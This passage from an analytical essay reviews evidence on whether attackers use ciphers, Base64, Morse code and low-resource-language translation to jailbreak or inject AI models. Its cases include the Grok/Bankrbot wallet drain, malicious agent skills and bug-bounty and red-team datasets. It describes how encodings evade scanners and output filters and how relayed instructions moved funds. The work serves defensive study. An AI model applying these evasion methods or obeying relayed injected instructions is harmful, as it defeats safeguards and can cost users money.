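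Nobody has confirmed that the page deceived a working advertisement checker. Unit 42 also describes twelve other pages in detail, including some meant to trigger payments, delete databases or obtain good reviews. It classifies all twelve as social engineering, and one as also using inserted computer syntax. It doesn't classify any as using an encoding to get past the model's safeguards. These attackers told much the same kinds of lies as the hackers whose prompts Cisco Talos recovered.

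### Base64 in add-ons for agents

Encodings turn up more often in skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with programs, that give an agent new abilities, such as working with spreadsheets. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. They searched for suspicious features, ran the 4,287 skills that had any, and confirmed 157 (0.16% of the total) as malicious. Unlike the web searches, their search specifically included Base64 and similar encodings.

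The 157 skills contained 632 malicious features, of which 15 (2.4%) were obfuscated code, a category that includes Base64 and other ways of disguising a program. The researchers distinguished 110 "data thieves", which download and run an attacker's code, from 16 "agent hijackers", which try to override the agent's instructions. Thirteen of the data thieves used obfuscated code, and none of the hijackers did. In this collection, then, attackers used encodings to disguise software and wrote in plain language when they were trying to influence a model. But with only 16 hijackers, the true rate could still be nearly 19% by the rule of three, and a single publisher produced more than half of the malicious skills, so the cases are far from independent.

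*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes how attackers use Base64 or misleading wording to get a skill past the scanners that check it before distribution. The skill then opens the user's computer to remote control. In one example, a supposed cryptocurrency trading skill included a Base64 command that the computer's command line decoded and ran, so the model did not have to decode anything. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) also reports a group of five skills with Base64 installers among 131 malicious ones.

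### Morse code and a cryptocurrency wallet

Damianakis and Psounis also examined 13 well-known injection incidents disclosed between 2024 and 2026. Only one used wording designed to be hard to inspect, or two if documented variants count. The set is small, favours systems connected to other tools, and includes flaws that security researchers found and reported, so it isn't a sample of criminal attacks. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) describes a technique that conceals malicious instructions until a trusted environment decrypts them. Researchers devised this technique rather than observing it in an attack.

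A case from May 2026 is closer to the feared scenario, because someone appears to have used an encoded message to take real money. It involved Grok, a chatbot that publicly answers users on the social network X, and Bankrbot, an automated service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions requested in posts. Bankrbot creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. On May 4, Bankrbot announced that it had sent three billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to a stranger.

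According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the stranger had posted a message to Grok in Morse code. Grok reportedly translated it into English and published the result, an instruction to Bankrbot to send the tokens. Bankrbot received this plain-English reply and treated it as an order from the wallet's owner. Both systems did something close to their normal jobs, and neither had to produce the kind of harmful text that safety training covers.

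The evidence for the transfer is much better than the evidence for the Morse code. The transfer appears in a public ledger, but the stranger deleted the original post and CryptoSlate could not examine it. CryptoSlate's account relies on other posts from the time, some of which suggest that the message mixed Morse code with other tricks. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* repeats the main story from two news reports, which value the tokens at $200,000 and $150,000. CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an entry in its collection of AI incidents, gives two ranges of its own in an AI-written summary. Neither entry is an independent investigation, so they don't make the story more certain. Bankrbot's developer said that 80% of the funds had come back.

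The accounts also differ on how the wallet got permission to make such a transfer. Grok's wallet held a digital membership token that reportedly expanded what it could do through Bankrbot. The AI Incident Database reports that the attacker sent the token to the wallet beforehand, whereas CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker had identified it there. If the attacker did send it, the attack relied on that step as much as on the message.

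Bankrbot also had a weakness unrelated to Morse code. Its developer said that an earlier version ignored all replies from Grok to stop one AI system from passing instructions to another. The developer had left this rule out when rewriting the software. With the rule, Bankrbot would have ignored Grok's reply however the original message was written. A spending limit or a list of approved recipients could also have stopped the transfer, even if both systems misidentified who was giving the instructions.

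It is harder to tell whether the attack would have worked without the Morse code. Grok might have refused to repeat the same instruction in plain English, or it might equally have repeated it. None of the accounts describes anyone trying the plain version.

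## Speakers of low-resource languages and translated attacks

Anyone who sees Morse code in a public post can guess that the sender had an unusual reason for using it. But people usually write in isiZulu just because they speak it, and nothing in the text shows when a message is an attack.

This limits what a developer can do. Refusing every request in a Caesar shift would inconvenience few people apart from puzzle enthusiasts. Refusing every request in isiZulu would stop some attacks but shut out millions of speakers. Even treating the language as a warning sign, as a filter might treat Base64 inside Base64, would put all those speakers under suspicion.

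### Accident and intent in the 2023 experiments

Deng and colleagues simulated both their unintentional and intentional cases in 2023. For the unintentional case, they sent their translated requests to GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT) and GPT-4 with nothing added. For the intentional case, they attached the English role-play jailbreak with the most votes on a prompt-sharing website, reasoning that an attacker would choose it too.

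Without the jailbreak, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of requests in English, 4.3% in high-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource languages. In Bengali, the rate was 28.3% for GPT-3.5 and 12.7% for GPT-4. With the jailbreak, GPT-3.5's rate was 72.1% in English and averaged 80.9% across the nine other languages, while GPT-4's was 28.3% in English and averaged 40.7% in the others. Most of the malicious user's success thus came from the English role play, and translation added about nine percentage points on GPT-3.5 and twelve on GPT-4.

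The labels "intentional" and "unintentional" describe prompts better than they describe people. Someone who puts a plain request through Google Translate to avoid a refusal is acting deliberately, but the request would look just like one in the unintentional test. *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2024) also classified attacks by their prompts, calling an attack intentional if it used one of seven jailbreak templates. The "unintentional" rates therefore also measure how often the simplest kind of translation attack succeeds.

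An attacker can choose among languages more freely than an ordinary speaker can. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of requests on average in the three low-resource languages, but 22.9% of the requests drew an unsafe answer in at least one of the three, and 27.3% did so in at least one of all nine languages. The average is the better guide to what a Bengali or Swahili speaker faces, while the higher figures apply to someone who uses a translation tool to retry a request in each language.

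Deng and colleagues reported a still higher figure from a preliminary test in which they machine-translated 15 prompts into 30 languages. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe responses about 11% of the time in high-resource languages and 55% of the time in low-resource ones. OpenAI had published those prompts as examples designed to get past safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to what happens when people ask their own questions.

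### How much low-resource text appears in the logs

No one appears to have published the share of low-resource languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M or WildChat, but other figures set an upper limit. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that 52.9% of the exchanges in that log were in English, 13.4% in Chinese and 11.6% in Russian. Spanish, French and German made up another 7.4%, and all other languages made up the remaining 14.7%. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, English made up 78.0% and languages outside the same six made up 11.3%.

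Those remainders also include Japanese, Arabic, Korean, Turkish and Portuguese, so the true share of low-resource languages must be much smaller. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) ranks Portuguese second among the languages in the log, ahead of Russian. Russian accounts for 2.8% of exchanges, so Portuguese probably accounts for at least as much, which would lower the upper limit for low-resource languages to below 9%.

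Counts of rare languages also depend heavily on method. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* reports more than 150 languages, whereas Zhao and colleagues report 65 for the same log. The two groups used different detection software, and Zhao and colleagues counted only languages with more than 100 user prompts. Some of the extra languages are presumably errors, because a three-word message gives the software little evidence to identify its language. The cut-off removes many of those errors, but it also removes languages whose speakers sent 100 or fewer prompts.

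*Whose Facts Count?* (2026) compared the languages of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M with estimates of the languages that internet users speak. Arabic speakers make up an estimated 5.2% of internet users, so a representative sample would have included about 31 conversations in Arabic, but the sample had only one. Hindi and Indonesian also had one each, and all three languages have far more text online than isiZulu. By the rule of three, a language absent from a sample of this size could still account for up to 5,000 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

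*ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection, has much the same gap. It covers 142,808 conversations from several chatbots in 95 languages, but 61.8% are in English and 18.0% in Japanese, and no other language reaches 3%. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) cautions that WildChat may not reflect real use across languages because its users are self-selected.

Company figures show a much less English-speaking public than the public logs do. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least a million active users in June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had gained share fastest since July 2023. A language can therefore be nearly absent from the public logs even when a million people use it with one company's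 model.

OpenAI does not give the share of each language, however, and its regularly updated *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down use by topic, region, age and type of first name but not by language. Anthropic published figures by country in September 2025. Use of Claude in Indonesia was 0.36 times the level expected from its working-age population, compared with 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. These figures do not show whether a user in Lagos wrote in Yoruba or English. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, lists language among the usage statistics that AI companies could compute from data they already hold.

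Even a good estimate of a language's share would say little about the risk to any one speaker. The expected number of unsafe answers in a language is

*U* = *M* × *h* × *u*

where *M* is the number of messages in it, *h* is the share that ask for something harmful, and *u* is the share of those that get an unsafe answer. The logs bear on *M*, and tests such as Deng and colleagues' estimate *u*. Suppose that a million Burmese speakers each send 30 messages a month, and that one message in 10,000 concerns something like self-harm. That makes 3,000 such messages. If the model handles 1% of them unsafely, 30 people a month get a dangerous answer, and at 10% it is 300. The 30 messages and the one in 10,000 are invented, and no published figure for *h* seems to exist for any low-resource language.

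### Why speakers may not use their own language

A language may be absent from the logs because models are bad at it. Misra, Zamir and colleagues tested this idea in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), using Microsoft's estimates of AI use in 147 countries and territories. In countries whose dominant language is low-resource, 9.9% of working-age people used AI tools in 2025, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Much of that difference reflects income, electricity, internet access and age. After adjusting for those factors, the researchers estimated that use in low-resource-language countries was 2.1 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, a gap equal to about 20% of actual use.

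The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 38%, and two of the four statistical methods gave intervals that just include zero. Assigning one language to each country is also crude. Misra and colleagues class Nigeria and Kenya as high-resource, presumably because English is an official language in both, although many people there mainly speak other languages. They class Indonesia as low-resource but list Indonesian among the languages with a moderate amount of text. They also put Bengali in that middle group, whereas Deng and colleagues count it as low-resource because it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl.

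The study did not measure whether poor answers drove people away, but there is separate evidence that the answers are poor. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) cites a test of 16 models in 17 African languages, which found that the models performed much worse in those languages than in English or French. It also cites a survey that found more than 98% of African languages had no language model support.

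A Yoruba speaker who gets better answers in English has a good reason to ask in English, and their messages will then be logged as English. If they ask about self-harm, they also benefit from whatever safety training the model has had in English. This reduces accidental exposure to unsafe answers for people who speak both languages, but not for those who speak only Yoruba, who presumably make up a larger share of the people still writing in it. If models improve at Yoruba faster than their safeguards do, more people will use it and the number of unsafe answers could rise.

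### Looking for people who switch languages

*Speak Easy* (2025) argues that users whom a model refuses in English can rephrase the request in another language, and notes that nearly half of WildChat is not in English. That shows users have the opportunity to do this, but most of the non-English text is Chinese or Russian, and there is no reason to think that many of the people who wrote it were avoiding refusals.

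A few documented attacks involve switching languages. In March 2023, a user of Microsoft's Bing Chat posted that part of a role-play jailbreak had started working again in Mandarin. One of the 78 shared jailbreaks that Liu and colleagues classified that year relied on translation, and Unit 42 found the same instruction repeated in several languages in 2.1% of the web injections it detected. The languages named in these sources are mostly ones with plenty of training text, such as Mandarin, French and Russian. No public record appears to describe a malicious user who chose isiZulu, Hmong or another low-resource language to get an answer that a model had refused to give in English.

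The recovered hacker logs often mix languages, but with a more ordinary explanation than an attempt to get past safeguards. In one set of files, the headings and the instructions to the AI agent were in English and the operator's working notes were in French. Cisco Talos took this as evidence that the operator spoke French, and did not list switching languages among the ways users had got past safeguards.

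The usual ways of studying chat logs would miss many language switches. For example, the single-exchange filter that Jiang and colleagues used removes anyone who changed language within a chat. Zhao and colleagues counted the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts in WildChat, many of them exact copies of text circulating online. The most frequent appeared 3,903 times, from 211 users. This kind of count would not work for translation attacks, which, like encoded ones, have no common wording.

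Other studies exclude all conversations that are not in English. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with WildChat's 478,498 English conversations, which left out the other 54% of the dataset, and then removed the English ones labelled as adversarial. Both steps suited its purpose of studying ordinary conversations that go wrong, but they would probably have excluded a conversation in which the user switched from English to Hmong after a refusal.

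WildChat has the data needed for a direct search. Its public version includes a scrambled form of each user's IP address and the languages their browser accepts, and Zhao and colleagues note that researchers could use these to link one person's conversations. A program could look for refusals followed by a similar request in a language that appears neither in the browser settings nor in the user's other messages. A person would have to read the results, because language students and professional translators would produce some false alarms and a Zulu speaker's browser may well be set to English. No published study appears to have tried this.

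### Failure rates since 2025

On plain requests, the gap between languages has become small for the leading commercial models. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* tested six models in ten languages in 2025, using 200 harmful requests from a public collection called HarmBench. It then repeated the requests with two jailbreaks. One is a prompt that sets rules to discourage refusals, which its designers had optimised against GPT-4o. These are the unsafe rates for three of the models with and without that prompt:

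| Model | Request | English | Chinese | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain | 4.0% | 5.5% | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o | With jailbreak | 15.0% | 32.5% | 82.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Plain | 6.0% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | With jailbreak | 0.0% | 45.0% | 13.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 6.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With jailbreak | 94.5% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 81.0% |

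GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to eight of 200 requests in English (4%) and 16 of 200 in Bengali (8%), a difference that could be chance. Claude was safer in Bengali than in English. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, showed the pattern Deng and colleagues found in 2023 even more strongly. The risk to speakers of low-resource languages therefore depends on the model, and local developers may be building on cheap open models.

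The jailbreak changed the results for the two commercial models. GPT-4o's rate rose to 15% in English but to 82% in Bengali, a difference far too large to be chance. An attacker with this jailbreak would gain a great deal from translating the request, while a Bengali speaker asking a plain question would face little extra risk. In 2023, Deng and colleagues had found roughly the reverse, that language made a large relative difference to plain requests and a smaller one when the jailbreak was present.

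The amount of training text in a language does not fully explain the effect. Claude's rate under the jailbreak was nearly as high in Chinese as in Swahili, and much lower in Bengali. The study's other jailbreak, which rewrites the request as a logical formula, succeeded on GPT-4o 61% of the time in English and 63% in Bengali. A developer who tested Bengali with only plain requests, or only this second jailbreak, would have found no special weakness in that language.

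*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, published in May 2026, covers languages with much less text. Afrikaans and Swahili each make up about 0.01% of Common Crawl, and isiZulu and isiXhosa about a tenth of that. When the researchers sent single translated requests to seven commercial models, the rate of harmful answers stayed at or below 10% for every model except DeepSeek's, which reached 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. English had the lowest rate on every model, but the differences in rate between languages were not statistically significant. The test used only 47 requests, so DeepSeek's two figures represent about eight and six answers, and a moderate gap between languages could easily have gone undetected.

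The paper exaggerates the improvement by comparing its results with a harmful rate of 83.49% for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili in 2023. When Deng and colleagues tested plain requests, the three low-resource languages averaged 14.9%. Bengali had 28.3%, so the other two rates add up to 16.5 points, and Kiswahili's cannot have been higher than that. The 83.49% almost certainly comes from the test with the role-play jailbreak attached. For plain requests in Kiswahili, the rate fell from at most 16.5% on GPT-3.5 to 10% or less on most of the newer models.

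Longer conversations succeeded far more often. The researchers took conversations in which people had broken down a model's resistance over several messages, machine-translated them, and sent the messages one at a time. The share of harmful replies ranged from 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans and from 41.8% to 70.9% in Kiswahili, depending on the model. In isiXhosa and isiZulu it ranged from 21.8% to 58.2%. The models also gave more irrelevant and garbled replies in those two languages, so poor comprehension probably explains the lower rates, as with Hmong in 2023. Rates in English were generally higher, so an attacker who already spoke English would usually have gained nothing by translating.

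These models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested newer ones on 670 prompts in English and three other languages, and scored them from 0 to 1 for safety. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across all four languages, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three. Three languages are a small sample of the world's thousands, and a perfect score on a fixed set of prompts does not rule out a weakness like GPT-4o's in Bengali.

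Results for agents are similar. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested whether agents would help with illicit tasks over several turns, and found that they were not consistently more likely to help in languages other than English. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences between languages. This may be partly because agents use tools less reliably in other languages, so they carry out some steps of a harmful task without achieving its goal.

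### Translated tests and what native speakers write

Nearly all of these tests used prompts translated from English, so their rates can be lower or higher than what speakers experience.

The most obvious problem is mistranslation. *CultureGuard* (2025), a project to build safety data in several languages, translates each item back into English and keeps it only if its safety label stays the same. The May 2026 study of African languages also translated its prompts back and kept only those that scored well above average for similarity to the original, which left 47 single requests from a set of more than 300. Such checks remove garbled text, but a stiff, literal translation may pass more easily than the idiomatic sentence a native speaker would write.

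Translation errors do not explain every gap between languages. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), native speakers rated 50 prompts translated by GPT-4o in each language for naturalness and fidelity. No prompt got the lowest score on either scale, and in one set 41 of the 50 got the top score for fidelity. The paper concludes that translation quality is an implausible explanation for the differences it found in how much safety training disadvantages speakers of different languages. GPT-4o translates better than the tools of 2023, though presumably not in every language.

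A faithful translation can differ from how people type. The Bengali for "make tea" is "চা বানাও", but someone with an English keyboard may write "cha banao" in Latin letters. A test in the standard script does not measure how a model handles the Latin spelling, and software that identifies languages may not recognise it as Bengali. Text in official spelling also poorly represents messages full of abbreviations and local slang.

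Bilingual people often mix languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (2024) found that mixing English with another language made safety filters worse at detecting harmful prompts. But GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the mixed sentences from English originals, following human-written examples, so the results may not hold for sentences that bilingual speakers write themselves.

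The May 2026 study offers the closest thing to a direct comparison between machine translation and native speakers. Native speakers received the machine-translated opening of a conversation, corrected it, sent it to a model, and carried on in their own words towards the same harmful goal, with up to ten messages. The researchers compared their success with that of the machine-translated scripts:

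| Language | Machine-run script | Human testers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

The English results are a strong reason to doubt the claim in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* that translation quality is the critical factor. The English conversations needed no translation, yet human testers raised the success rate in English by 15.3 points, more than the average of 11.5 points in the four African languages. The testers could adapt to the model's replies, and that alone could explain the improvement in most of the languages.

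Individual skill also mattered a lot. One isiZulu tester succeeded in 29.2% of attempts and another in 78.8%. Kiswahili had only one tester. A cleaner experiment would have native speakers correct every message in the script without changing its strategy. Even that would measure how well native speakers attack a model, not what happens when they use it normally.

Translated prompts also carry over English-speaking countries' ideas of what is harmful. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fraud involving *jeonse*, a South Korean system in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit instead of monthly rent. Translating a general English prompt about scams would not produce this example. The test covers ten countries with 50 topics each, half of them specific to the country. A language model with web search proposed the topics and wrote the requests in the local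 language, and two native speakers per country chose the best. An automated attacker then turned each request into three jailbreaks.

GPT-5.4 gave at least partial help with 47.1% of these jailbreaks on average, with rates of 40.4% for the United States, 33.8% for Türkiye and 63.8% for the United Arab Emirates. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped at least partially with 30.4% for the United States and 61.8% for South Korea. These rates are much higher than those for plain requests because every prompt was a jailbreak, and the researchers had kept attacks that worked on other models. Each country had its own prompts, so the gap between South Korea and the United States could reflect harder prompts as well as weaker safeguards in Korean.

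Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models from local developers. Models with lower attack success tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent replies (correlation −0.81), so several seemed safe mainly because they failed to engage with the request. A speaker who asked one of these models for help in a crisis would be unlikely to get dangerous instructions, but might not get a usable answer either.

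## Whether attackers turn to encodings when simpler means fail

In most of the records described so far, attackers could often get what they wanted with a false claim or a role play, so they had little reason to try a cipher. On the worst-case view, the records are therefore a poor guide to what would happen under stronger safeguards, because how often people use a method depends on the defences they face.

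*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) formally models an attack as a session in which the attacker sends a series of prompts, using each response to improve the next prompt. The model draws these sessions from a probability distribution that depends on both the application and its defence, so changing the defence also changes the attacks. Pfister and colleagues therefore distrust tests that use fixed collections of prompts, many of which AI companies already block.

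A simpler version shows what the argument needs. Suppose everyone starts with simple means, which work for a share *s* of attackers, and a share *w* of those who fail then try a cipher. The share of all attackers who try a cipher is

(1 − *s*) × *w*

As an invented example, if simple means work for 80% of attackers and one in ten of the rest tries a cipher, 2% of all attackers try one. If a better safeguard cuts the success rate of simple means to 5%, that share rises to 9.5%, because more attackers fail with simple means and one in ten of them still tries a cipher.

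Records from a period of weak defences give only the product of the two factors. The same 2% could arise if simple means worked for just 20% of attackers and one in 40 of the others tried a cipher. In that case, the better safeguard would raise the figure only to 2.4%. The dispute is therefore about *w*, the share of attackers who turn to a cipher when simple means fail, and the best evidence on it is what people do after a refusal. In the abuse reports, six users met a refusal and none of them turned to a cipher. But even if those six were a random sample, *w* could be as high as 39%, since there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the six would try one.

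A blocked attacker can also try the same method again. If a role play works in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. So a safeguard may have to be very strong before switching to a new method is worth the effort.

A company could test the argument properly by comparing each technique's share of attacks before and after it tightened a safeguard. It would need to count people as well as prompts and follow what each blocked person did next. It would also need a comparison group, because ciphers might become more popular for unrelated reasons. Some safeguards cover only certain subjects, such as chemical weapons, so requests about hacking could serve as the comparison. If the argument is right, more people should start using ciphers for the protected subjects but not for the others. No company appears to have published such figures.

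### Testers who attack strong defences for money

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bug bounty that Anthropic ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added filters on users' prompts and the model's answers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would draw detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported jailbreaks drew answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's.

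Participants tried encodings, along with role play, gradual escalation and splitting a task into harmless-looking parts. Sharma and colleagues do not say what share of reports used encodings, but in most reports participants reworded the question, replacing dangerous terms with vaguer or more innocent ones. The two main strategies in the most successful reports were rewording and making the model write at such length that some of the text matched the grading scheme.

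These testers had money at stake and faced a far stronger defence than most criminals face, yet they mainly turned to plain words. Ciphers were probably unattractive because Anthropic had trained the filters on translated and otherwise altered text, and had taught the prompt filter to block attempts to set up a coded exchange. The prototype was also too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44% of normal Claude traffic. This evidence suggests that attackers adapt by exploiting whatever weakness the defender has left, which may or may not involve ciphers.

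Ciphers were more successful in a public challenge in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article by Anthropic on the same research, reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats over a week. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The article lists ciphers and encodings among the most successful strategies, along with role play, replacing harmful words with innocent ones, and prompt injection. It doesn't report what share of the successes used each strategy, so ciphers could account for most of them or only a few.

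The participants used ciphers to get past the filter on the model's answers, not to exploit a gap in the model's safety training. Cipher attacks could therefore become more common as companies add filters, even if mismatched generalization has become a minor problem.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. On its ordinary service, it could investigate an account that repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness. An attacker who has to try hundreds of ciphers may lose the account before finding one that works.

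### Contests and Scale's dataset

Prompt-hacking contests have produced many more attacks, but their categories and goals limit what researchers can learn from them about encodings. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) based its taxonomy partly on prompts that contestants submitted, but its obfuscation category includes typing errors. Pfister and colleagues collected 279,000 attacks through Gandalf, an online game in which players try to extract a password from a guarded model. The attacks are public, so researchers could search them for encoded text. The share of encoded attacks in this game might not hold elsewhere, though, because a password is much easier to disguise than several pages of technical instructions.

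The most detailed figures come from the company Scale AI. Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced testers attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The testers used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, with up to 30 minutes for each attempt and no limit on messages. They succeeded 685 times and labelled each success with its main tactic. Scale released a dataset of 537 successful conversations after removing sensitive material, but the published counts by tactic cover all 685 successes:

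| Defence | Requests that succeeded | Successes by direct request | Successes by obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERTA | 87.9% | 111 of 211 (53%) | 32 of 211 (15%) |
| LAT | 75.4% | 26 of 181 (14%) | 60 of 181 (33%) |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 51 of 169 (30%) | 44 of 169 (26%) |
| RR | 51.7% | 40 of 124 (32%) | 28 of 124 (23%) |

Obfuscation was the main tactic in 164 of the 685 successes, or 24%. A similar category made up only 7% of successes among the students in Rome whom Giarrusso and colleagues studied. Scale's category includes encoded text and foreign languages, but also synonyms and harmful requests buried in harmless text. In their comments, Scale's testers often describe giving new names to forbidden things, and a few mention stylised text, the subcategory that includes Base64. The share for encodings alone is unknown and could be far below 24%. Scale's testers were all native English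 speakers from the United States or Canada, so its figures are a poor guide to how often other attackers would use translation.

The four defences allow a rough test of the adaptation argument, since the requests and the underlying model were the same. DERTA was the easiest to beat. More than half of the successes against it were direct requests, and obfuscation made up a smaller share than it did for the other defences, as the argument predicts. Among the other three, however, the share of obfuscation falls as the defence gets harder to beat.

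The shares can also be misleading because they cover only successes. Obfuscation's share rose from 15% against DERTA to 23% against RR, even though its successes fell from 32 to 28, because other tactics succeeded fewer times. The counts do not show how often testers tried it. Different testers also worked on different defences, and some had learned from earlier ones.

The testers' comments are better evidence that people switch tactics. One wrote that obfuscation and redefining words were much more necessary against RR, which produced gibberish whenever certain terms came up. Another found that a favourite trick hardly worked on LAT and soon devised a replacement. Skilled testers evidently adapt when a defence changes, but most of the new tactics they describe were still in readable English.

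### A curated set of jailbreaks

Ciphers look much more common in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, where they appear in 19 of the 28 jailbreaks. Of the 15 jailbreaks that came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, 11 use ciphers. But in most of the reports that Sharma and colleagues describe from the same programme, attackers reworded the question.

The way the researchers chose the 28 probably explains the contrast. They included each technique once, however many people had used it, and they needed attacks that a program could apply to hundreds of questions. This second requirement favoured ciphers, which can encode any question, over rewordings devised for a single question. If 500 people had reworded their questions and 11 had each invented a cipher, a set chosen this way could contain all 11 ciphers and none of the rewordings. So the 19 of 28 doesn't measure how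 common ciphers are, even among professional testers.

### Whether the answers are any good

An attacker gains little from a successful jailbreak if the answer is wrong. Souly and colleagues examined this problem in *StrongREJECT* (2024), a benchmark that scores how specific and convincing answers are. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they found that many published attacks made a model comply but also made its answers worse. When they applied jailbreaks to harmless general-knowledge questions from MMLU, accuracy fell.

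Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named this loss and measured it more rigorously. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, so the researchers used biology and mathematics questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse these questions, then jailbroke them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own safety training and reworded sums to mention things like bombs. If *B* is the original model's accuracy and *J* is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it does not refuse, the jailbreak tax is

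(*B* − *J*) / *B*

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. The most damaging attack cut its accuracy by about 91% in relative terms, so the jailbroken model solved only about 8% of the problems it answered. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest relative drop was 26%. An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy fell, so an attack that nearly always got an answer could still produce mostly wrong ones.

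The eight attacks included translation into Chinese, Serbian and Swahili, but no ciphers. On the hardest mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B lost more than 40% of its accuracy under the translation attack. Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger models did not generally lose less accuracy than smaller ones when jailbroken. If that held for all attacks, developers could expect jailbreaks to keep reducing accuracy as models improved.

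*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, published in May 2026, found the opposite for its 28 jailbreaks. The researchers applied them to five multiple-choice tests of biology and scientific reasoning, using five Claude models. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, since a determined attacker would do the same. They chose the baseline without a jailbreak in the same way. Averaging the accuracies they report for the five tests gives these figures:

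| Model | No jailbreak | Average under 28 jailbreaks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 |

Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum thinking. Opus lost no accuracy on one test, and about two thirds of its loss came from another, on planning gene-cloning experiments, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%.

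The accuracy lost to role play and prompt injection dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed low. The loss from complex ciphers fell more gradually, because each stronger model could decode some that the weaker ones couldn't. In a check of three models' transcripts, success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79). Base64 and Morse code barely reduced the stronger models' accuracy, while a few elaborate ciphers still reduced it substantially for all of them. An attacker who needs an elaborate cipher to beat a strong defence may therefore still get worse answers than these averages suggest.

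The two studies probably disagree about larger models because they tested different attacks. The most damaging attacks in *The Jailbreak Tax* used another language model to rewrite the prompt. The researchers instructed that model not to change the question, but it could still add distracting or misleading material around it. A cipher preserves the question exactly, so a model that can decode it loses no information. Better models can decode ciphers more reliably, but they can't recover details that rewriting has removed.

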